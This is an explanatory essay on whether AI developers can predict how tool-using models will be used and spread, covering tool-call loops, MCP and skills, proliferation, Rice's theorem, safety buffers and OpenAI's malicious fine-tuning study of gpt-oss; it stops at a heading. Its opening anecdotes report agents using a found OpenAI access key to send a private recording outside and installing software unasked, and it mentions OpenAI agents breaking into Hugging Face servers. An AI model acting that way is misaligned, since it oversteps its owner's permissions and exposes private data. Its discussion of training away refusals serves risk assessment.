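# Releasing AI models that can learn new tools: can developers predict how they will be used and how far they will spread?

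## What is released, and how a model uses tools it was not trained on

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its abilities are stored in billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A developer releases a model by making it available to people outside the organisation that built it. Many released models can operate other software, called tools, such as search engines, calendars, payment systems or a computer's command line. Users can attach tools that the developer never tested, including tools written after the model's release. This makes it hard for the developer to predict what people will do with the model and how far its abilities will spread beyond the developer's control.

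The programmer Peter Steinberger's experience shows the difficulty on a small scale. In November 2025 he connected WhatsApp to Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. (An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results.) By his account in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, the connection took an hour to build, and support for images took a few hours more. Then, on a trip to Marrakesh, he sent a voice message without thinking, asking about a restaurant. The agent answered, although he had built nothing to handle audio.

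When he asked how, the agent listed the steps it had taken. The message had arrived as a file with no extension, so the agent inspected the start of the file to identify its audio format, then converted the file with ffmpeg, a common media converter. It looked for a transcription program but found none installed. It then found an access key for OpenAI's services on the computer and sent the recording to OpenAI for transcription.

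This is Steinberger's recollection of what an agent reported, so the details may be inaccurate, but another agent did something similar. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a reporter who forwarded voice memos to an agent running on the published version of the same software, which downloaded and installed a transcription program and saved the transcripts to the desktop. One agent sent a private recording to an outside company and the other installed new software, without either owner choosing the method.

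Anthropic had trained the model, Steinberger had written the connection, and other people had written the converter and the transcription service. None of them had planned for voice messages. Steinberger's program, later renamed OpenClaw, is a scaffold, which is a program that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop.

### The tool-call loop

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as an interface to a program outside the model, which the model uses by writing a function's name and inputs. Some tools collect information (checking the current time), some change something (posting on a website), and some only compute (a calculator). In every case the model only writes text, and according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own".

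Suppose a cinema writes a booking function in December 2026, months after the training of the model that will use it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives sample definitions for tools that search for films and list showtimes. A booking tool in the same style, slightly simplified, might look like this:

```
name:         book_seats
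description:  Reserve seats for one showing.
              Get the showing_id from get_showtimes first.
inputs:       showing_id (text, required)
              seats (whole number, required)
```

A user asks for two seats for *Star Wars* on Friday evening and gives a postcode. The loop then runs as follows.

1. The scaffold puts the user's request into the context, which is the text the model has in front of it, together with the definitions of `search_movies`, `get_showtimes` and `book_seats`.
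2. The model writes `search_movies("Star Wars")`, inside markers that distinguish a call from an ordinary answer.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the context: the film has the number 204.
4. The model continues from this longer text. It writes a call to `get_showtimes` with the film number, the postcode and Friday's date. The result lists showings at 18:10 and 20:45, each with its own identifier.
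5. The model writes a call to `book_seats` for the 18:10 showing. The cinema's server returns an error, because only one seat is left, and the scaffold adds the error to the context too.
6. The model writes a new call for 20:45, the server confirms the booking, and the model writes a sentence telling the user. That reply contains no call, so the loop ends.

The model's weights did not change, and nobody wrote a rule for full showings. Everything specific to the new tool came from a few lines of description, which the model used through in-context learning, meaning that it did a new task from instructions or examples in the context. A more cautious scaffold might have stopped after the error and made the user choose, but whoever writes the scaffold decides that, and this is often not the model's developer.

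Training still contributes to a model's ability to use new tools. Lambert describes tool use as a skill that models need training to acquire, from examples in which the context lists some tools and the model must pick one and fill in its inputs correctly. He adds that developers of open models have to train them for whatever tools users may connect. So developers intend their models to work with tools not used in training, even though they cannot list all of those tools.

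### From five fixed tools to a command line

Early tool use was much more closed. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, gave a model with 6.7 billion weights exactly five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator into English and a calendar. They wanted the model to learn when a call is worth making without paying people to label examples, so they had the model label its own training text. For each tool they wrote a prompt with a handful of sample calls. The model then proposed calls at points in ordinary web text where it assigned a high enough probability to starting one. The researchers ran the proposed calls and kept a call only if

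L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the next few pieces of text when given both the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with the call but no result. The threshold τ is how much a call must reduce the error to be kept. For instance, in a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, dividing the two numbers makes the "29%" that follows easier to predict, so that call would tend to be kept. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the same text with the remaining calls inserted.

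Adding a sixth tool would have required another round of sampling, filtering and training. In their tests, Schick and colleagues also allowed at most one call per input to keep the model from getting stuck in a loop of calls, so it could not feed one tool's result into another. A developer releasing such a model could have listed everything it could reach. One step of the method already resembled the later approach, though, since the model wrote its candidate calls from a few examples in a prompt, before any fine-tuning.

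Later developers train a model on a wide range of tools and normally add a new one by giving the model a description to read at the time of use. Wang and colleagues note that five or ten descriptions fit easily into the context, but with hundreds, a separate search step usually has to shortlist the relevant ones first.

General tools loosen things further. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, separates narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a particular cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as a web browser or a program that runs any code. One of his examples is access to a user's files on Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach them through a dedicated Drive tool, but also through a browser with the user's login, or through code execution with the right access token. Leaving out the dedicated tool therefore doesn't settle whether the model can get at the files. Steinberger's voice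 message belongs here as well. His agent did not read a description of a transcription tool. It had a command line, and it put together a transcription procedure from programs and services it could reach from there. (How much added tools raise measured performance is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

### What MCP and skills changed

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to models, in November 2024. Before that, developers had to build a custom connection for every new data source. With MCP, the owner of a service or anyone else can write one small program, called a server, that any application following the standard can use. Under the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), an application requests a server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and input format, the information a model needs to use it.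 A server can also notify the application that its list has changed. The tools available to a model can therefore change from day to day without any action by the model's developer.

Outsiders began using MCP within weeks of its publication. Stein records an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar tools in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August. The standard reached its fifth version in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the standard's software kits.

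Skills give an agent know-how, in contrast to the functions supplied by an MCP server. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and other files. Only the skill's name and description are in the context from the start. If the skill seems relevant to a task, the agent reads the full instructions and opens further files only as needed. In Anthropic's example, Claude could already read PDFs but had trouble filling in forms, so a skill adds written guidance and a script that extracts a form's fields. The agent can run that script without loading it into the context, so a skill can hold far more material than the context could. Anthropic launched the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard in December, so that a skill written for one company's agent can work in another's. Anthropic also warns that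 a malicious skill can direct an agent to leak data.

### What the developer can still do after release

Most people use the best-known models through hosted access, where the model runs on its provider's computers and users send requests to it. Restricted access is usually hosted access for a group that the developer selects. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

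| Form of release | Monitor use | Revise | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, for requests that pass through its computers | Yes: safeguards, terms or the model itself | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
| Restricted access | Yes, and it knows who the users are | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | Only what users choose to publish | Only by issuing a new version; old copies stay as they are | No |

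A developer that hosts its model can see much of how the model uses tools because of the tool-call loop. In OpenAI's description of its own version, the application sends the model the tool definitions, the user's request, the call and the call's output before the model gives its final answer. If the model runs on the developer's computers, all of that data arrives there. The developer could notice that somebody has attached a booking tool, but it can't see what happens at the cinema afterwards.

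CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found uses of Claude that could have supported biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Hosting mattered here because a developer whose model runs on a user's own hardware would have had trouble seeing these uses and could not have closed an account. But hosted safeguards also block work that developers would presumably want to allow. When OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the safeguards on Anthropic's hosted models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate.

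A company that hosts a model can change its terms quickly, and for reasons unrelated to safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that on 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw on their flat-rate plans. One agent running all day could use computing worth $1,000 to $5,000, while the top plan cost $200 a month. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that by mid-May the company was bringing outside scaffolds back under a separate monthly credit. Anthropic had some control over how subscribers used OpenClaw, but in the meantime they could still pay the full rate or run OpenClaw on another company's model, since it works with several.

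### How abilities spread

Proliferation is the spread of an ability to people or organisations that its first developer does not control. Publishing a model's weights is the most direct route. Someone can also steal the weights, or a person with legitimate access can leak them, on purpose or by accident. A competitor can collect a hosted model's answers in bulk and train another model to imitate them, which passes on some of the ability without access to the weights. Another team can also develop the same ability independently. Secure storage helps prevent theft and leaks, but not independent development.

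Part of a tool-using model's ability may lie outside its weights. The code for OpenClaw, for example, is free, and The Next Web reports that users had made 47,700 copies of the project by early March 2026. Anyone with a reasonably capable model can add a scaffold like this, or a folder of skills, to extend what the model can do, and a developer can't prevent that even by keeping its own weights perfectly secure.

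### Ability, use and harm

People who argue about whether a release is predictable are often forecasting different things. They may be forecasting the model's ability with tools it may later receive, its downstream use by people other than the developer, or the harm or benefit that follows. Success at forecasting one of these is fairly weak evidence of success at forecasting the others.

The voice message revealed an unexpected ability, which a test could in principle have found beforehand by giving the model a command line and an unlabelled audio file. But no test of the model would have shown how many people would want such an assistant. Steinberger himself made a similar misjudgment. He had wanted one since April 2025, but assumed that the big laboratories were all building it and moved on to other projects. By November he was annoyed that it still didn't exist. The components were available,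 but someone had to combine them. Five months later, more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running, according to an estimate cited by The Next Web.

The number of those copies does not measure harm or benefit. Similarly, Stein writes that a wide range of possible actions for tools "does not itself constitute harm", though some of those actions may be harmful, alone or in combination. His download figures are even less direct evidence of harm or benefit, since they show that somebody installed a tool but not that an agent used it. Forecasting harm also requires knowing what the agents can access, since the same model may run one agent with access to a restaurant guide and another with access to a bank account. It also depends on who directs the agents, how often they make mistakes and whether anyone can undo the damage.

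## Why tools learned from context make later uses hard to predict

Steinberger's voice message is one instance of a more general argument, which has four steps:

1. What a model ends up doing depends on the model, its tools, its instructions and its setting, all in combination.
2. The developer fixes only the model.
3. Other people supply the rest, mostly after release.
4. Tests before release therefore cover only a small part of what people could later do with the model.

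If this argument is right, a developer can't work out a model's later uses by testing it. Most of the argument is sound, but the claim that the developer determines only the model is only roughly true. The conclusion about tests also needs another assumption before it has any bearing on what a developer can predict.

### What a model does depends on more than the model

*Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of the field, divides a tool-using system into five parts: a controller (usually the model), a set of tools, the environment the tools act on, a perceiver that passes feedback to the controller, and a human who gives instructions. Stein adds that an agent's tools determine which actions it can take, while its configuration determines how much it does without asking. Siri checks with its user at most steps because Apple set it up that way,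 but a programming agent can take many steps from one prompt if its user has changed its permissions.

Later uses are hard to predict because several factors affect them and those factors interact. If every tool added a fixed amount to what a model can do, a developer could test the tools one at a time and add up the results.

Early evidence of this came from *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (Hsieh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model needs worked examples of a tool or can manage with the manual alone. The researchers renamed 200 commands from Google Cloud's command-line software so that the models could not know them from training. They then created 50 tasks that each required at least two commands. The manuals for all 200 commands were too long for the context, so they used a simple keyword search to select the relevant ones.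 They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong commands.

| In the model's context | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| The task and worked examples (best result) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| The task and the relevant manuals | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Each model had the same weights in every row. Without the manual, a model tended to fall back on software it had seen in training. Once, when the worked examples didn't cover how to set a port, the model made up an option, `-P`, that belongs to a Linux copying command. A score of 0.45 is still far from reliable, and scores fell again when the manuals ran past 600 words.

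The benefit of tool manuals also varied widely by task. When judging whether statements about pairs of photographs were true, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0 with neither manuals nor examples and 63.4 with manuals alone. On a set of science questions, the same change raised its score only from 78.25 to 79.91. Someone who saw only the science result might reasonably conclude that tool manuals hardly matter.

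Hsieh and colleagues then tried tools that were new to the model. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo the documentation for Grounding DINO, which finds objects matching a description, Segment Anything, which traces an object's outline, and XMem, which follows an object through a video. The model also had an image generator, Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it to replace a bench with a blue sofa, it wrote a program that found the bench, traced it and generated the sofa. When they asked it to track a cat in a video, it combined the object finder and the outline tool with the video tracker. Other developers had just published both combinations, as Grounded-SAM and Track Anything, but the model had no information about either project.

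These were a few illustrations, with no success rate, and they are mixed evidence on whether such uses can be predicted. The manuals described each tool separately, so tests of single tools would have missed the combinations. But people had already thought of both combinations. Anyone who asked what an object finder and an outline tool might do together would probably have come up with something similar. OpenAI, which made the model, would have had to ask that question about other people's tools, including some that were only months old.

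### What the developer fixes

The claim that the developer controls only the model describes a case somewhere between hosted access and open weights. The developer controls more than the weights when it hosts the model, and less when it releases them, because users can then retrain the model.

A model's weights limit what it can do less than one might expect, even when nobody changes them. A small model can store only so much, and a developer might assume this limits what people can do with it. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) examined this limit for the simple case of recalling facts. They compared in-weight learning, where training stores the facts in the model, with in-tool learning, where the model learns to look them up.

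Suppose a database lists several attributes for each of N people, and attribute *a* has V*ₐ* possible values. Picking out one value takes log₂ V*ₐ* bits. A model with P weights of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*b*P) possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every database that it might have to memorise. It follows that

P ≥ (N / *b*) × Σ log₂ V*ₐ*

where the sum runs over the attributes. In the researchers' experiments, every invented person had a birthplace (7 possibilities), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which comes to about 31 bits per person. They cite evidence that real models store around 2 bits per weight. At that rate a million people would take about 16 million weights, and two million people would take twice as many.

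A model with a lookup tool avoids this growth. It has to recognise which attribute a question is about, write a query, copy the person's name into the query, and copy the returned value into its answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that a model with at most eight layers can do this for any number of people. The size it needs depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of names or values.

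They also trained small models either to memorise facts or to look them up with a tool. The memorising models needed roughly eight more weights for each additional fact. The models with a lookup tool began by memorising too, but at around 1,000 facts they switched to a general rule for writing queries, and the size they needed levelled off. After the switch, they could also answer from databases they had never seen in training. This finding matters most for prediction, because anyone who connects a different database changes what the model can answer without changing the model.

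The same researchers fine-tuned existing models of up to 8 billion weights. The models learned to write queries in fewer than 20 training steps and did almost as well as before on a general language test. Memorising took far longer and made the smaller models noticeably worse at that test.

The proof covers only the recall of facts from a structured database, and the data were artificial. It does not establish that a small model with the right tools can plan or do research. Storage may also matter less for the largest models. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) found that frontier models encode nearly all the facts they were asked about but fail to recall many of them. But a lookup tool would still help with yesterday's prices or a company's private records, which even a larger model would not have seen in training.

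Some evidence suggests that tools help small models with more than recall. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) trained models to repair faulty Python code by working through a tool step by step instead of reasoning in ordinary prose. Even models of up to 3 billion weights learned to use extra computation well this way. The models needed training to do this, so the result is weaker evidence about what a user could achieve just by attaching a tool. But a developer that judged a model's abilities by its size alone would probably underestimate some later uses.

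### Equipment newer than the training data

The claim that other people supply the rest later is easier to check, because tools have release dates. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) built a scaffold called Coscientist around OpenAI's GPT-4. The model could search the web and technical documentation, run Python code and send an experiment to laboratory equipment. The equipment included a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between wells on a plate. The robot's manufacturer had released a heating and shaking module for it after GPT-4's training data ended.

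The researchers asked for two well-known reactions that join carbon compounds. GPT-4 looked up the reactions, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program used the wrong name for one of the module's functions, and GPT-4 corrected it after searching the documentation. The corrected program ran successfully, and chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

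In another test, GPT-4 had to write instructions in a language used by a commercial laboratory that runs experiments remotely. The language was unfamiliar to the model, but given its documentation, GPT-4 wrote code that the laboratory ran on a caffeine sample. The equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample, which the researchers took as a sign that such laboratories need better automatic quality control.

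In these experiments, people chose the goals, stocked the chemicals, connected the equipment and moved the plates by hand. GPT-4 needed a hint to think about how colours absorb light before it could identify coloured liquids from light measurements. The module was newer than GPT-4's training data but not necessarily newer than its release, so OpenAI might have been able to test the two together, but it would have had to think of liquid-handling robots and then of this accessory.

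Boiko and colleagues withheld their full code and prompts for safety reasons, but acknowledged that others could reproduce the outcomes with agent frameworks already under active development. Withholding them may have slowed imitators a little, but neither the team nor OpenAI controlled all the parts needed to build a similar system.

Later models still depend on documentation. According to *ParaTool* (2026), even models trained in general tool-calling need a particular tool's documentation in the context for its details. In chemistry, *AutoLabs* presents a system of several agents that correct their own work as they plan experiments. The research system Kosmos goes much further than Coscientist did. According to *Speak to a Protein*, it works on a task for hours, reading thousands of papers and running tens of thousands of lines of analysis code. In a run that long, nobody writes out the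 sequence of actions beforehand, not even the person who requested the run.

Newer models still make mistakes with tools. *ParaTool* notes that long documentation takes a lot of computation to process and raises the risk that a model will make things up. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling*, by Hao, Jin and colleagues, reports that models often fail at multi-step tasks because they know too little about the tools, and that simple knowledge drawn from individual cases gave strong and reliable gains. So a model that fails with a tool in a developer's test may succeed later, once somebody has written down what went wrong.

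### Counting the combinations

Stein's survey of public MCP servers counted 177,436 tools. The number of different pairs is

177,436 × 177,435 / 2 ≈ 15.7 billion

The order of use often matters too. For example, deleting a file before reading it has a different result from reading it first. Counting both orders gives 31.5 billion pairs of tools. There are also about 931 trillion sets of three tools, not counting different orders or longer chains.

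At one second per test, trying every unordered pair once would take about 500 years. A thousand computers could finish in six months, so a very determined developer could perhaps test every pair. Testing every set of three would take the same computers more than 29,000 years, and Steinberger's agent had already gone beyond pairs to handle one voice message. A single test of each combination would also be weak evidence of what it does in later use, since the result could change with the instructions or with the accounts and files the agent can reach.

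The problem is smaller than these numbers suggest. Most pairs, such as a cinema booking tool and a protein database, have no sensible joint use. Many others are near-duplicates, so a developer that has tested one calendar tool with one email tool has learned a good deal about similar pairs. If, for illustration, all the tools fell into 1,000 kinds, there would be 499,500 pairs of different kinds. Testing them would be a large task but would take an ordinary amount of computing.

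Actual use is also concentrated. Stein found that 84% of servers offer tools for only one area of work. Servers published by established companies and other registered businesses held 8,469 tools, under 5% of the total, but accounted for 45 million of the 78 million recorded downloads. Those tools can be combined into about 36 million pairs, roughly 0.2% of all pairs.

The count is too low in other ways. It leaves out private tools and code that an agent writes for a single task. A command line also counts as only one of the 177,436 tools, although it can do the work of thousands of the others.

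Testing only a small share of the possible uses doesn't by itself make predictions bad. Pollsters often forecast how tens of millions of people will vote after questioning a couple of thousand, because their sample resembles the rest. The argument therefore has to assume that later uses will differ from the tested ones in ways that matter. For most uses this is probably false. An agent that can book cinema tickets, for example, can most likely book theatre tickets too.

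The assumption is more plausible when someone deliberately looks for what the testers missed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example that involved no new tool. After the release of a model that links images with text, users found they could markedly improve the pictures made with it by adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (a video-game graphics system) to their requests. A tester could have typed those words on the first day, but they weren't an obvious thing to try.

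### What computability theory rules out

Some results in the theory of computation limit how far mathematical analysis of the system can replace sampling, though less than they might appear to.

A language model that reads a bounded amount of text can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so by itself it cannot carry out every computation. Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that adding an external memory removes this limit without changing the weights. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, and the memory held both data and prompts. In each cycle, a short program fetched the next prompt, filled in stored values and sent it to the model. The program then searched the reply for changes to make to the memory, including which prompt to use next.

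Schuurmans wrote prompts that made this system simulate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and a universal one can carry out any computation that any other computer can. This one had 15 states and two symbols. When it reads a 0 in state A, for example, it writes a 0, moves one place to the right and goes to state B. The model had to produce text that made exactly those changes in the memory.

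Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for either symbol, which leaves 29. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model got each one right. With the settings used, the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so if every possible step is correct, a computation of any length is correct too.

The result is about what is possible in principle. Schuurmans found the model's behaviour brittle, could not get it to follow "if, then, otherwise" instructions reliably, and did not succeed with every model tried. The result also requires unlimited memory, which no real system has. A later paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), points out that the result depends on outside programs to manage the exchange between model and memory. It argues that these additions are useful in practice, but that language models can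 be universal without them.

The other relevant result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

To prove this, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints "yes". Take any program that never prints anything, and build a new one that runs it and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" only if the old one finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether the old one ever finishes. But Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no procedure can do that for every program, so the checker can't exist.

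Together, the two results imply that if people can give a model unlimited memory and any instructions they like, no procedure can correctly decide in every case whether the resulting system will ever do a particular thing.

A developer can still prove things about particular programs, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". If a system must stop after a fixed number of steps, running it on a given input will show what it does on that input. Restricting an agent's tools can also give a guarantee. An agent with no means of reaching a bank can't make a payment, whatever it computes, but the developer of the scaffold has to make sure that a browser or command line doesn't provide another route.

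Rice's theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises certainty, but it contributes little to the practical difficulty of predicting how a model will be used. It also applies to every laptop, and manufacturers have a fair idea of what people do with laptops. The theorem concerns a checker that has the whole program, whereas a model's developer doesn't yet have the tools and instructions that later users will supply. Not having them would make prediction hard even if the theorem were false.

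Developers can also still make statistical forecasts. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 tasks at random from real use and finds no harmful outcomes. If it can reliably recognise harm, it can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful outcomes is below about one in 1,000. The estimate holds for later use only while that use resembles the sample. And for a model that handles a billion tasks, a rate just under one in 1,000 could still mean nearly a million harmful outcomes.

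### Electricity, computers and rare harms

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that electricity and computers were also general-purpose technologies. Nobody in 1900 could have listed the appliances that people would one day plug in, but power companies learned to forecast total demand well enough to plan power stations, without knowing when each household would use electricity.

This works because individual choices partly cancel out. Suppose a million people each have a 1% chance of using a model for some purpose on a given day, independently of one another. The expected number is 10,000, and the actual number will usually be within about 200 of that. The forecaster doesn't need to know who those people will be or which tools they will combine. Forecasters may be able to predict total use of AI tools in a similar way. Stein, for instance, fits a simple exponential curve to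 monthly downloads of MCP servers.

The objection seems right about ordinary use. A developer deciding how many computers to buy, or which common mistakes to fix first, mostly needs totals and averages, and the billions of possible tool pairs matter little to either decision.

But the same arithmetic helps much less with rare uses, which may be the ones that matter most for safety. Suppose each of the million people has a one-in-a-million chance of using the model for something catastrophic. The expected number who do so is one, but there is a 37% chance that nobody does and an 8% chance that three or more people do. Even these figures assume that the forecaster knows the one-in-a-million chance, which a test on 3,000 tasks could not come close to establishing.

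People who intend harm also have an incentive to depart from past patterns because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, familiar kinds of misuse are much easier to identify and prevent. Electricity customers have no such reason to defeat a power company's forecast. The assumption that errors are independent can fail as well, because many agents run on the same few models. Stein warns that a fault in a widely used model would reach every agent built on it, and the errors would then add up instead of cancelling out. Something similar happened in the "flash crash" of 2010, when, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount, automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

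The reply does not cover every kind of harm. Banks can forecast card fraud and insurers can forecast house fires because they have records of many similar cases. Common misuse of AI models may prove just as predictable. The harms that are difficult to forecast are severe, rare and unlike anything in the records. Even for those, an attacker may need more than the model. Coscientist needed a stocked laboratory and people to move the plates. A forecaster who can't list all of a model's uses may still be able to estimate how many people have a laboratory.

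Computers are also a less comforting precedent than the objection implies. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the internet began as an academic tool designed without security in mind, and that its defences were still incomplete after decades of patches. Growth in the number of users was much easier to forecast than how some of them would attack others. Society coped partly by fixing problems after they appeared. A developer that publishes a model's weights largely gives up that option, which is one reason some researchers want developers to plan for the worst plausible use before release.

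## The case for assuming the worst plausible use before release

Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 other researchers made the case for this kind of planning in 2023, when tool use was still new. In their paper, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, they discussed "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They saw three problems:

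1. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably, during development or after release, and the developer may not notice them.
2. Developers can't reliably stop people from using a released model to cause harm.
3. Models and their abilities can spread quickly, including to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can reach.

Anderljung and colleagues' evidence for unexpected abilities included discoveries that users had made after release. For example, users found that simply asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. Anderljung and colleagues also compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on her tools. They noted that most available tools were designed for people, and that models might improve faster once companies designed tools for them. MCP servers and skills are examples of tools designed for models.

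Harm is hard to prevent partly because the same ability can serve good and bad purposes. A company and a propagandist may both want persuasive copy, and a developer can't tell during training which of them will ask for it. In 2023, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than build it. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model that February, users posted them on public websites within a week.

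The problems are worse in combination. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds nothing alarming and publishes the weights. A year later, somebody builds a tool that gives the model a dangerous ability. Anyone with a copy of the weights can add the same tool. The developer learns too late that it should have kept the model from spreading. Anderljung and colleagues point out that this can also happen when a rival reproduces a model or a thief steals it. Developers presumably guard weights more carefully when they believe a model is dangerous, so a model with an unnoticed dangerous ability may be fairly easy to steal.

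They called open release an important public good, but thought that developers might need to hold back the weights of the most capable models until they could show that release was safe. Security researchers do something similar when they keep a software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it.

### The safety buffer

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) turned this concern into advice about testing. They reviewed post-training enhancements, which are tools, prompts, scaffolds and light further training that improve a model after its main training. Any fine-tuning needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. If GPT-4's training compute cost $50 million, as they estimate, those shares come to $500,000, which many organisations could afford,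 and $5,000, which many individuals could afford.

Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available. They argue that developers should still treat the result as a lower bound, because somebody may find a better enhancement later. To allow for this, a developer can use a safety buffer, starting safeguards before the model's measured ability reaches the level judged dangerous.

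Suppose that experts consider a model dangerous once it scores 80 on some test, and that a new model scores 60. These two numbers are invented, but tests of agents with added written instructions have reported an average gain of 16.6 points and a largest gain of 25.7. Applied to this model, they give

60 + 16.6 = 76.6

60 + 25.7 = 85.7

The average gain would leave the model below 80, so a developer that planned for it would release the model without extra safeguards. That would be a mistake if anyone achieved the largest gain, which would take the model well above 80, and an attacker can try many enhancements and keep the one that works best. To allow for the largest gain, safeguards would have to start at 80 − 25.7 = 54.3, which this model has already passed. If the developer allowed only for the average gain, they would start at 63.4.

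A drawback of the larger buffer is that a model that scored 55 would face the same safeguards, even though an average gain would raise its score only to 71.6.

The calculation is also crude. A gain on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. If the testers had already given the model good instructions, the score of 60 would include some of the gain, and adding the full gain would count that part twice. On the other hand, an attacker could gain more by combining instructions with tools and further training. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined enhancements have diminishing returns, but they had too little data to check. Without knowing how much all the enhancements together could add, a developer has to guess how large the buffer should be.

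A developer can also build a buffer into the test. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 Anthropic policy under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore trigger safeguards while failing most of its attempts.

They add that a developer may need less of a buffer if it can monitor how people use the model and block risky enhancements. With open weights it can do neither, so it has to rely more on testing before release.

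### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI tested for the worst case before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do after training the refusals away. So the OpenAI team retrained the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

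The team assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. In one stage of training, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a general science test. For biology, the team also trained the model to answer specialist questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve puzzles from hacking competitions using a command line and a browser.

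The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The retrained model did substantially better in biology, partly just because it no longer refused to answer. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below o3 on the others, and it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It generally did slightly better than other open-weight models, but the team had not retrained those models in the same way, so the comparison may understate their worst cases.

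In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every model the team tried in simulated networks scored zero without hints. The browser barely helped, since the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing its time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

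The study probably did not find the true worst case. The team put most of its effort into training and used simple scaffolds, although many later users will find it easier to add a scaffold than to retrain a model. The team tried several other methods in cybersecurity, and none added more than four percentage points, but they also cite work by others in which more elaborate scaffolds improved performance. The cybersecurity result is also specific to a model from mid-2025. If bad time management and clumsy tool use were holding that model back, a better agent may not have the same weaknesses.

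METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release, and OpenAI adopted nine of its 17 recommendations. One of METR's remaining concerns was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't see how far o3 was from the High threshold.

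### Lower thresholds for open weights

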